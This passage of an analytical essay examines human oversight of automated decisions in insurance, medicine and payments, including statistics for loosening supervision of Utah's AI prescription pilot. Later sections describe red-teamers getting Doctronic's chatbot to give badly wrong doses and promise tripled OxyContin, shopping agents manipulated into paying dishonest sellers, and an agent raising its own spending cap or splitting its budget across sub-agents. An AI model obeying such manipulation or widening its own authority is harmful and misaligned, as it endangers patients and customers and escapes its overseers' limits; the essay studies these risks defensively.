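The British Post Office case shows how long people can keep accepting a machine's figures. For years, Post Office investigators treated shortfalls reported by the Horizon accounting software as money that the people running its branches had taken or lost, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the software could cause such shortfalls. Automation bias is only part of the explanation, because the Post Office also withheld evidence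 of faults from defendants.

### Cigna's batch denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had reduced this review to a signature. Its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system checks each test or treatment against a list of the conditions Cigna covers it for. Claims that don't match go to a company doctor, who signs the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

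According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000, which would have taken about 40 hours at that average speed.

One error the review missed was Cigna's refusal to pay $350 for a Maryland man's vitamin D test, which had confirmed that he was deficient. He appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal against such a denial, so appeals could correct only a small share of any mistakes.

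PxDx removed the expense of doctors' time. Processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. When it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. The former executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Many of the denials may have been correct. The documents show how quickly the doctors worked but don't show how often they were wrong.

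Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine care, that the review happens only after treatment, and that the system is not AI. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". ProPublica describes it as a list and a matching rule, which makes it more like Robodebt than a language model, but a doctor can sign a language model's denials just as quickly.

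Patients in the California lawsuit, which began in July 2023, allege that Cigna let PxDx make decisions that their health plans reserved for a medical director. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six patients.

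The judge also rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, which he said would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He ruled on what the plans' wording requires and did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed a schedule, running until March 2027, for filing arguments on whether the case can cover everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

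### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns private plans under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The program nH Predict estimates what care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the program's output instead of doctors' judgement to refuse nursing care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says that the program only helps plan care and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

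The judge dismissed several of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota expressly left open whether the company uses nH Predict to decide coverage. It ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether it was designed to replace doctors, and how the company rewarded and disciplined the staff who used it. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code.

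The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict. The timing fits the families' allegation, but a change in the company's policies or staff could also have caused the increase. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over damages, including whether members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

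### Medicare's WISeR trial

In January 2026 Medicare itself began a planned six-year trial of AI-assisted review in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. In the trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), technology companies check whether certain treatments, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for worn knees, meet Medicare's existing rules. A doctor can request approval before treating the patient (prior authorisation). Otherwise a company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

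WISeR's rules require a licensed clinician, rather than the AI, to make any decision to refuse payment. Cigna's denials also carried a doctor's signature, so this rule will protect patients only if the clinicians have the records and the time to disagree with the AI. They may also feel pressure to agree with it, because Medicare pays each company a share of the spending it averts, adjusted for quality. A company that hurried its clinicians could therefore profit from wrong refusals, unless appeals and quality checks exposed them.

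### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Reviewers who rarely do the work themselves may become worse at spotting mistakes. They are also the people who would have to take over if someone switched the AI off.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to point out growths on the screen. The centres used the AI only on some days. The study compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

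Before they began using AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients on days without the AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (likely range 1.6 to 10.5). On days with the AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was better than on days without it but no better than before they started using it.

The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see patients from the waiting list. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with the AI, so the doctors were much busier. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found the decline after adjusting for age and sex.

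The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not adjust for it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, regards this as an important gap, since a hurried examination finds less. She also points out that detection rates were low by American standards even before the AI was introduced. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

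Three months is also a short time for doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less focused and less motivated without the AI. If so, they might recover quickly once the AI was permanently removed.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed a Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Adenoma detection without the AI held steady, and the doctors who had been good at it before stayed good.

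Henry and East (2026), however, suggested in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the AI might be distracting doctors with trivial growths. In the same data, doctors had found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without the AI but only 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answered that there were only 47 cancers in all and that most were too large for the AI to make much difference. They thought hidden differences between the patients were a more likely explanation.

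The risk is plausible but unproven. A firmer answer would require a trial that randomly assigned some doctors to use the AI for a year or more and then tested all the doctors without it.

### Better ways to review

Some reviewers improve a machine's work, and others make it worse. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those who could use a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors who had the model must have passed over a good deal of its correct advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view. However, doctors working with the AI did not do clearly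 better than the AI alone.

A reviewer is useful where she can recognise the cases the machine gets wrong. Several designs aim to make that more likely:

| Design | What it changes | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second reading | The reviewer decides before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments with AI advice |
| Planted test cases | Known errors appear among the real cases | Visual searches without AI |
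| Minimum review time | The reviewer cannot approve at once | An experiment that delayed the AI's advice |
| Second AI as checker | Other models rate each recommendation | A randomised trial with doctors |

In a *blind second reading*, the doctor would decide about the lisinopril herself and then compare her answer with the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a version of this with 199 people. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. Together these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Blind reading also takes as long as doing the work without an AI, so it makes more sense for a sample of cases than for all of them.

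*Planted test cases* measure the catch rate directly, which an agreement rate cannot do. A company could add an invented patient with high potassium to the doctor's queue, see whether she stopped the renewal, and cancel it automatically if she didn't. Airports similarly add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback led people to miss fewer targets. Planted errors might therefore keep reviewers alert as well as test them, provided the errors resemble those the AI really makes.

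A *minimum review time* of even 30 seconds would have made Cigna's batches impossible, but a doctor can spend 30 seconds on the wrong page or without reading anything. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed and suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task. Recorded review times are still useful to an auditor, since an average of 1.2 seconds makes a proper review almost impossible.

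Two radiologists usually read each mammogram in English breast screening, and both may tire towards the end of a batch. In a trial with nearly 1.2 million women, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the two read some batches in opposite orders, so that they would not both be tired when reading the same woman's mammogram. This sensible idea made no difference to the number of cancers found.

Explanations also have a mixed record. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that showing doctors which parts of an image had influenced a biased AI did not remove the harm from its advice. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a model's written reasoning helped doctors find and correct its errors in radiology cases. *Trusting the Tool* suggests that results differ because explanations reduce over-reliance when they make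 an answer easier to check than to work out. A doctor can easily check "Potassium was normal on 3 March", but not a coloured patch on a scan.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a second AI as a checker in their next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and saw a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three AI models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a likely range of 1.4 to 13.9.

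This is encouraging, because the extra models pointed the doctors to doubtful cases and left the decision with them. But the doctors received both kinds of help together, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, and real errors may be harder to detect because the checking models may share them.

AI checkers can also defer too readily. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, AI agents stated their own view of a scan and were then given false findings. How readily they deferred to those findings depended on who had supposedly supplied them. A company that uses one model to check another should therefore test the checker with planted errors too, and hide the first model's answer until the checker has given its own.

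## When is there enough evidence to loosen oversight, and who decides?

Utah's pilots rely on *staged release*, in which good results under close supervision count as a reason to loosen it. At Doctronic, doctors first approve every renewal, then check them all afterwards, then check a sample. Some plan like this is unavoidable, because the only way to learn how a system behaves with less supervision is to reduce supervision at some point.

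Results from a supervised stage reflect the combined performance of the AI and its supervisors. If no patient comes to harm while doctors approve every renewal, the AI may be safe, or the doctors may be catching its mistakes. To predict the next stage, somebody has to work out what the AI would have done alone. In Utah's first five months, neither reviewing doctor approved about 3% of the renewals the AI recommended. Without the prior approval requirement, those renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. Doctronic rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The early reports contained no examples of rarer, more serious errors, so it is still uncertain how often the AI would make them.

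### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose each patient has the same chance *p* of serious harm, and one patient's result doesn't affect another's. The chance that *n* patients in a row escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for *p* at the value that would make such a run happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

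Doctronic's original contract ended the first phase at 250 patients and the second at 1,250. The table adds 100 and 500 for comparison and applies each limit to a service that renews 5,000 prescriptions a month.

| Patients without serious harm | Highest rate still plausible | Patients harmed per month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% (1 in 34) | 148 |
| 250 | 1.2% (1 in 84) | 60 |
| 500 | 0.6% (1 in 167) | 30 |
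| 1,250 | 0.24% (1 in 418) | 12 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a record of 250 patients without serious harm is too small to tell a very safe system from one that seriously harms 1 patient in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without serious harm.

The evidence for any one drug is thinner still. Spread over 192 drugs, 250 patients average about 1.3 per drug, and one clean case rules out only harm rates above 95%. The amended agreement improves on this by counting each group of medications separately, but even the 2,250 approvals it may require average only about 12 per drug. Twelve clean cases rule out only harm rates above 22%. In practice, common drugs would make up most of each group's count. Apixaban is in the same group as aspirin, so the AI could qualify to renew apixaban based largely on aspirin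 renewals.

Counting prescriptions instead of patients also makes it less safe to assume that the cases are independent. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users come straight back for a second or third prescription. If the AI doesn't know that a patient's kidneys are failing, it may get all three wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, 250 prescriptions for 100 people provide only as much evidence as 100 independent cases, and the limit goes back up to 3%.

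All these figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 250 cases puts the upper limit on the AI's error rate at 2.4% instead of 1.2%.

Legion Health's numerical thresholds for psychiatric drugs allow some disagreement between doctors and the AI. The AI passes the first if doctors agree with it on more than 98% of 250 requests, so it can pass with up to four disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6% would have a 1 in 20 chance of passing.

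A spending cap makes a small trial more useful. If an agent makes 250 purchases without a mistake and can never spend more than $120 at a time, the plausible loss averages at most about $1.43 per purchase. The harm from wrongly renewing a prescription for apixaban has no such cap.

### What a monthly sample misses

In Doctronic's third phase, doctors would review 5–10% of renewals each month. Suppose they review 10% of 5,000 renewals, or 500, and 1 renewal in 1,000 has a particular fault, such as an overlooked interaction between two drugs. The chance that the sample contains at least one example is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. With a 5% sample, it is 22%.

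At the higher rate, doctors would need about six months to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. By then about 30 patients would have received a faulty renewal. The doctor who opened one of those records would also have to recognise the problem, and might reasonably take a single case for an isolated error.

Random samples measure common errors well, but for rare ones it makes more sense to choose cases by risk. Doctors could read every apixaban renewal and very few vitamin D renewals. They would still need a small random sample of all renewals, because a fault may turn up in a drug that nobody considered risky.

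### Why old results lose their value

A clean record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic describes regularly updating the AI's guidelines and safety settings and using clinical outcomes to train it. Yet the phases count patients who pass through "the system" without distinguishing between versions. If Doctronic retuned the AI after patient 240 so that it approved more requests, the first 240 cases would be evidence about a more cautious version.

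Restarting the count after every minor change would discourage useful fixes. A company could instead run the new version on old cases and examine each decision that changed. This works less well for a chatbot, since a new version may ask different questions and nobody knows how earlier patients would have answered them.

The users change too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its policy memorandum an unknown self-selection bias among the pilot's users. Early users may be younger, more comfortable with technology or better informed about their own health than later users. If a health system later sent all its renewals through the AI, the users would include people who had not chosen it.

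Some harms also take longer to appear than a pilot lasts. A patient may take tablets from a 90-day renewal for weeks before anything goes wrong. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* raises a slower risk. Doctors often use an expiring prescription as a reason to call a patient in and check on other health problems. If the AI correctly renews a statin for three years, the patient could miss a cancer screening, and a review of the AI's decisions would not show it.

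Measuring how often the AI agrees with doctors can't substitute for tracking what happens to patients. The American College of Physicians told the licensing board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the AI is safe to work independently. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies in varied groups of patients that count missed problems, wrong refusals and near misses as well as agreement with doctors. Doctronic's contract requires the company to report any bad health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", so the figures may omit a patient who collapses and never connects it with the prescription renewal.

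About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases, once it knew more about safety. This order is cautious, but it means the state may have to decide whether to loosen oversight before it knows how much patients benefit.

### Who sets the threshold?

The state makes the formal decision in Utah. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials claim "absolute authority" to change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. They also require "consistent safety" before the second phase, without giving a number for it. The company employs the doctors whose judgements supply most of the evidence, and it plans to extend the drug list.

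Doctronic also has a financial reason to want fewer escalations. It charges $4 for a renewal and gives patients a free video visit if the AI doesn't approve their request. Its contract lists the normal price of a visit as $39. At the rates in the published results, 100 requests would bring in $288 from 72 renewals and could lead to 28 free visits with a list price of $1,092. Doctors would consider nine of those 28 escalations too cautious, and avoiding them would save visits priced at $351, more than all the renewal fees. The list price overstates what a visit costs the company, and some patients won't take one up, but the financial incentive still favours approval. Requiring doctors to approve renewals beforehand would also be expensive, because two minutes of a doctor's time at $120 an hour would use up the whole $4.

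Doctronic has good reason to avoid dangerous renewals, because a death could end the pilot and badly damage the company. But even a company that is sincere about safety can find it easier to investigate refusals that cost it money than approvals that look fine.

The state says it has no interest in any company's finances, and nothing in the published documents contradicts this, but it does have an interest in learning from the pilot. Officials decided not to make access to health records compulsory partly because they thought the pilot's data would probably be worth more than the remaining risk. Patients carry that risk, but the state also gains from the data, and the public may well benefit too.

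A fairer method would set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, as the IDx-DR trial did, and have the results scored by people whose income doesn't depend on the system passing. Utah's independent review and outside auditors partly do this. Retail investing often has no pass mark. Robinhood's customers can let an agent trade without asking them, whether or not it has ever traded well, though they risk only the money in the account it uses.

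### The case for loosening

Waiting for perfect evidence also hurts people. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. State officials write that a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI could renew an eligible prescription in minutes. They have also heard anecdotal reports of other benefits, such as service in several languages and at any hour.

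The harm from the AI's errors should be compared with the harm from delays and mistakes in ordinary care. Suppose that waiting for a doctor leaves 1 patient in 50 without tablets, and that 1 in 100 of those becomes seriously ill. The wait seriously harms 1 patient in 5,000. An AI that removed the wait and seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 would be the better choice, even though some of the patients it harmed would have been safe with a doctor. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. National data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited, according to the policy memorandum.

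No doctor has to complete 30,000 supervised renewals before working alone, but there are two reasons to ask more of an AI. A doctor's training and licence are evidence that she can handle problems that weren't on any test. Her mistakes also affect only her own patients, while one fault in an AI can affect everyone who uses it.

Some loosening might improve safety. A doctor who spends one minute on each of 5,000 renewals works for 83 hours. In the same time, she could spend ten minutes on each of the 500 riskiest before they went to the pharmacy. If the one-minute reviews had become a formality, patients would lose little without them, and the riskiest renewals would get a serious check. This depends on being able to identify the risky renewals from the information available. The man with rising potassium would probably be missed because his request looks ordinary.

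### Can the authority be taken back?

On paper, Doctronic's authority is easy to withdraw, because the company's protection stops as soon as either side gives notice. The contract requires a final report within 30 days but doesn't include a plan for transferring patients to doctors. Because Doctronic can also end the contract, patients could lose the service for purely commercial reasons.

How much this matters depends on scale. If a doctor needs five minutes for each renewal, 5,000 renewals a month would occupy two or three full-time doctors, and many patients would have weeks of tablets left while the state found those doctors. A national service with 5 million renewals a month would need about 2,600 doctors. By then, clinics that relied on the AI might have reassigned the staff who used to handle refills, and the remaining doctors might be out of practice.

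Nolla's agreement requires doctors to resume approving every prescription after a serious incident, which is a good rule as long as the company still has enough doctors to do it. A regulator could test this by requiring a company to return a week's cases to doctors once a year, much as European trading firms must stress-test their systems. A permanent law would be harder to reverse than Utah's temporary contracts, so the state has more reason to settle these questions before passing one.

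Companies and governments sometimes take authority away from machines. Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys, and OpenAI pulled back its checkout. Few people depended on either product. Australia kept using Robodebt's income averaging for about three years after public criticism became intense, even though stopping the letters would not have deprived anyone of an essential service.

### Gradual disempowerment

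Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many small, reasonable delegations could add up to a loss of control that nobody chose, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any AI turning against people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill more of these roles, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to respond to them. Institutions that keep slower, costlier humans in charge may lose out to competitors that don't. Losses of influence can also reinforce one another, since people with less economic power find it harder to win political protection. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's influence over its own future.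 They call for research, regulation and international coordination to prevent it.

Staged release does not protect against this process, because it tests one delegation at a time. An AI might deserve authority over renewals, then over acne drugs, then over blood pressure treatment, and pass a fair test each time. The tests don't check whether enough doctors could still do the work, or whether patients could still find a person with the power to change a decision.

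*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises this account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It argues that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Accidents, lawsuits, strikes or elections could interrupt the process long before it became permanent. In Utah, a protest by eleven doctors won the licensing board a role in reviewing new proposals. Another possible objection is that people with reliable AI assistants could use them to notice the problem and organise against it. Defenders of these accounts might reply that noticing doesn't help much if everyone who slows down loses business to someone who doesn't.

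The cases in finance and medicine support the theory's claims that costs push companies to remove people and that reversal gets harder as dependence grows. But they are very weak evidence for its conclusion. Automatic refills are far from a permanent loss of human influence, and regulators can still intervene at many points in between.

### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of leading AI companies argued publicly about the same question in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These sources described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people.

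Those who hold this view often use the example of driverless cars. They argue that once statistics show software drives more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Madison Mills reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February interview that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

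Anthropic's rivals objected to the idea of a handover without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

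Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often desirable and could save many lives. Even some tasks might need limits, including developing more powerful AI without adequate human supervision. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

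Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

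These executives all sell competing products, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before. Their stated positions are closer than they appear from the argument, since they all say people should stay in control and are all automating more work. Robinhood's ready-made trading agents, for example, run on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The argument from driving depends on having enough evidence. In America, a little over one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would need to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. Fleets of cars can collect that much data, and police record the deaths. Few pilot programs in medicine could collect as much data or record outcomes as well.

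Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but decisions in finance and medicine can involve both. Renewing one prescription is a task, while deciding how many wrong renewals a state should accept in return for shorter waits is a political choice. So is deciding who must prove that a debt exists. If accountable officials set the threshold for approval, an AI that renews prescriptions has authority only over the task. If the company that makes the AI can retune it to approve more requests without anyone else's consent, the company is also making part of the political choice.

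## Where do the risks of unbounded autonomy concentrate?

Officials who set limits on an AI need some idea of how much damage a fault could do before anyone stops it. A rough measure of this exposure multiplies four numbers:

exposure = decisions per day × error rate × days until detection × harm per error

A service that makes 20,000 decisions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong takes 20 wrong actions a day. If nobody notices the fault for 14 days, there will be 280 wrong actions. At £50 each, they would cost £14,000 to put right.

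| Change to the service | Wrong actions before someone stops the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 280 |
| Cap of 5,000 decisions a day | 70 |
| Two-day delay before execution, with staff checking the decisions | 240 |
| Two-day delay before execution, with staff waiting for complaints | 280 |
| Detection after one day instead of 14 | 20 |

The cap works, but it leaves 15,000 requests a day for people to handle. The two-day delay prevents at most 40 of the 280 errors. If staff find the fault on day 14 by checking the AI's decisions, they can cancel the 40 wrong ones that haven't yet taken effect. If they rely on complaints, the complaints also start two days later, so all 280 errors take effect. Faster detection helps most in this example, and it doesn't slow the service down.

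Autonomy is unbounded when no hard limit restricts the number of actions or the harm each can do. The error rate is the hardest of the four numbers to guarantee, because 0.1% in ordinary use may become 100% after a bad update or a successful attack. The same service, at 20,000 actions a day, would then take 280,000 wrong actions in 14 days. A hard spending limit of £10,000 a day would keep the loss over that period to £140,000, even if every payment were wrong.

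The formula has two weaknesses. It averages harm, so it can't distinguish 280 errors that cost £50 each from 279 harmless ones and a death. It also assumes that somebody eventually finds and fixes a fault, but scattered mistakes with no common cause may continue as long as the service runs.

### Irreversible actions and repeated faults

Davidovic and Tourpe think the main risk of agent payments is that adaptive systems will make irreversible payments without proper controls. They are less worried about the use of probabilities, which payment companies have relied on for decades to detect fraud.

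Many actions are reversible only for a while. A pharmacist can cancel a wrong renewal until the patient collects the tablets, and a bank can stop a scheduled payment until the money leaves. A delay before execution gives staff more time to catch and undo errors. It is a good control for large transfers to new payees, but a poor one for tablets that a patient needs tomorrow.

Errors also do more damage when they come all at once. Two services might each make 20,000 decisions a day and average 20 wrong ones. In the first, each decision independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the daily number of errors usually falls between about 11 and 29. The second makes no mistakes on 999 days out of 1,000 and gets all 20,000 decisions wrong on the other day.

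A reviewer who sampled the second service for a year would probably find nothing wrong. Its clean record would be accurate but would not predict the bad day. Software is more prone to this pattern than a group of doctors, who are unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same morning. An automatic stop triggered by unusual totals would help the second service far more than the first.

One advantage of repeated faults is that once engineers understand a fault, they can search the records for everyone it affected and correct the software for all later cases. Nobody can search in the same way for every blood test that a tired doctor overlooked.

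### People who cannot easily object

Companies and governments often learn about a fault from the people it has harmed. Suppose 5% of people who receive a wrong decision complain, the share Cigna expected to appeal against its automated denials. The service above would then receive one justified complaint a day. If 0.5% of people who receive a correct decision also complain, it would receive about 100 unjustified complaints a day.

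Staff would have to find the justified complaint among the others and then check whether the same problem had affected other people. If they corrected only that case, the other 19 people affected that day would get no help. Robodebt continued for years in this way, even though people who challenged their debts could win.

Some people can't complain because they don't know anything has happened. A debtor may have moved house, and a patient with rising potassium may feel well. Others know but lack the records, time or confidence to argue. An organisation that makes decisions about these people needs a way to find its errors that doesn't depend on complaints, such as phoning a random sample of these people each week. It should confirm the facts before doing anything as serious as taking money from wages.

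### Agents that can widen their own authority

A spending cap protects a customer only if the agent can't change it. The man with the misread meter might set a £200 cap in his banking app and give his agent the password so that it can pay bills. If the same password opens the settings page, the agent can raise the cap. If he has told it to make sure the electricity bill gets paid, it may do this without any bad intention, as one more step in the task.

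The simplest protection is a separate login that can make payments but cannot change limits, add payees or create more logins. FINRA's suggestion that brokers deny agents access to systems that modify accounts has the same purpose.

Delegation can also let agents exceed a budget. Suppose an agent with a budget of £500 a month recruits five others to shop for it and gives each a copy of its authority. If each payment company checks only the agent it deals with, the five can spend £2,500 between them while each stays within its limit. To prevent this, fixed code has to ensure that no agent passes on more authority than it has, and that all the agents' spending counts towards a single total. The second condition is harder to meet because one program has to track every payment.

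The man also needs to be able to stop all six agents at once. If he disconnects the first but the other five keep valid tokens, the spending will continue.

### Manipulated agents

Error rates from ordinary use don't predict what happens when somebody tries to mislead an AI. In January 2026, shortly after Utah announced its prescribing pilot, the British security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), the testers got it to produce dangerous medical guidance, including badly wrong doses. The chatbot also said it would triple the standard dose of OxyContin, an addictive opioid painkiller. Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy called such systems "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career" in Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026).

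Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it gains from publicity about weak systems, but Doctronic's founders did not deny the results. They replied that language models in general have this weakness and that Mindgard had not tested the version in the Utah pilot. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

Pavelle told MedCity News that several controls outside the chatbot would have stopped a dangerous prescription. The pilot's AI can only renew existing prescriptions and can't change a dose, and other software checks doses against outside clinical databases. OxyContin isn't on the drug list because it is a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also reported that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

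If these controls work as described, a user could persuade the chatbot to promise OxyContin but could not get any. The tests produced no prescription, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a fixed limit failed. But Mindgard did not test those limits, so the evidence that they work comes from the company and the state. At the time, a doctor also had to approve every renewal.

A drug list gives less protection against misuse of the drugs on it. Pavelle reasonably doubts there is much of a black market for statins, but the list also includes apixaban and prednisone. A patient who conceals a recent bleed to avoid a doctor's appointment could get a dangerous renewal that is within every limit. Wrong advice can also hurt someone who already has the tablets at home and follows it.

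Controlled studies have found similar weaknesses in shopping agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and elsewhere simulated a market in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses, some of them dishonest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt to manipulate it, but under the strongest attacks some models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, sent all their payments to dishonest sellers. Even without manipulation, the agents so often took the first offer they received that replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

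*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah et al., 2025) reports randomised experiments on AI agents shopping in a mock online store. A product's position on the page affected whether the agents bought it, and small changes to its description could substantially increase its sales. The experiments tested models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

A mandate that names the permitted shops would block payments to an unlisted fraudster, whichever model the agent used. It would not stop a listed shop from rewriting its product descriptions to suit the agent's preferences. The customer would then overpay a little on many purchases, and none of them would look wrong.

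### Models that exceed their authority

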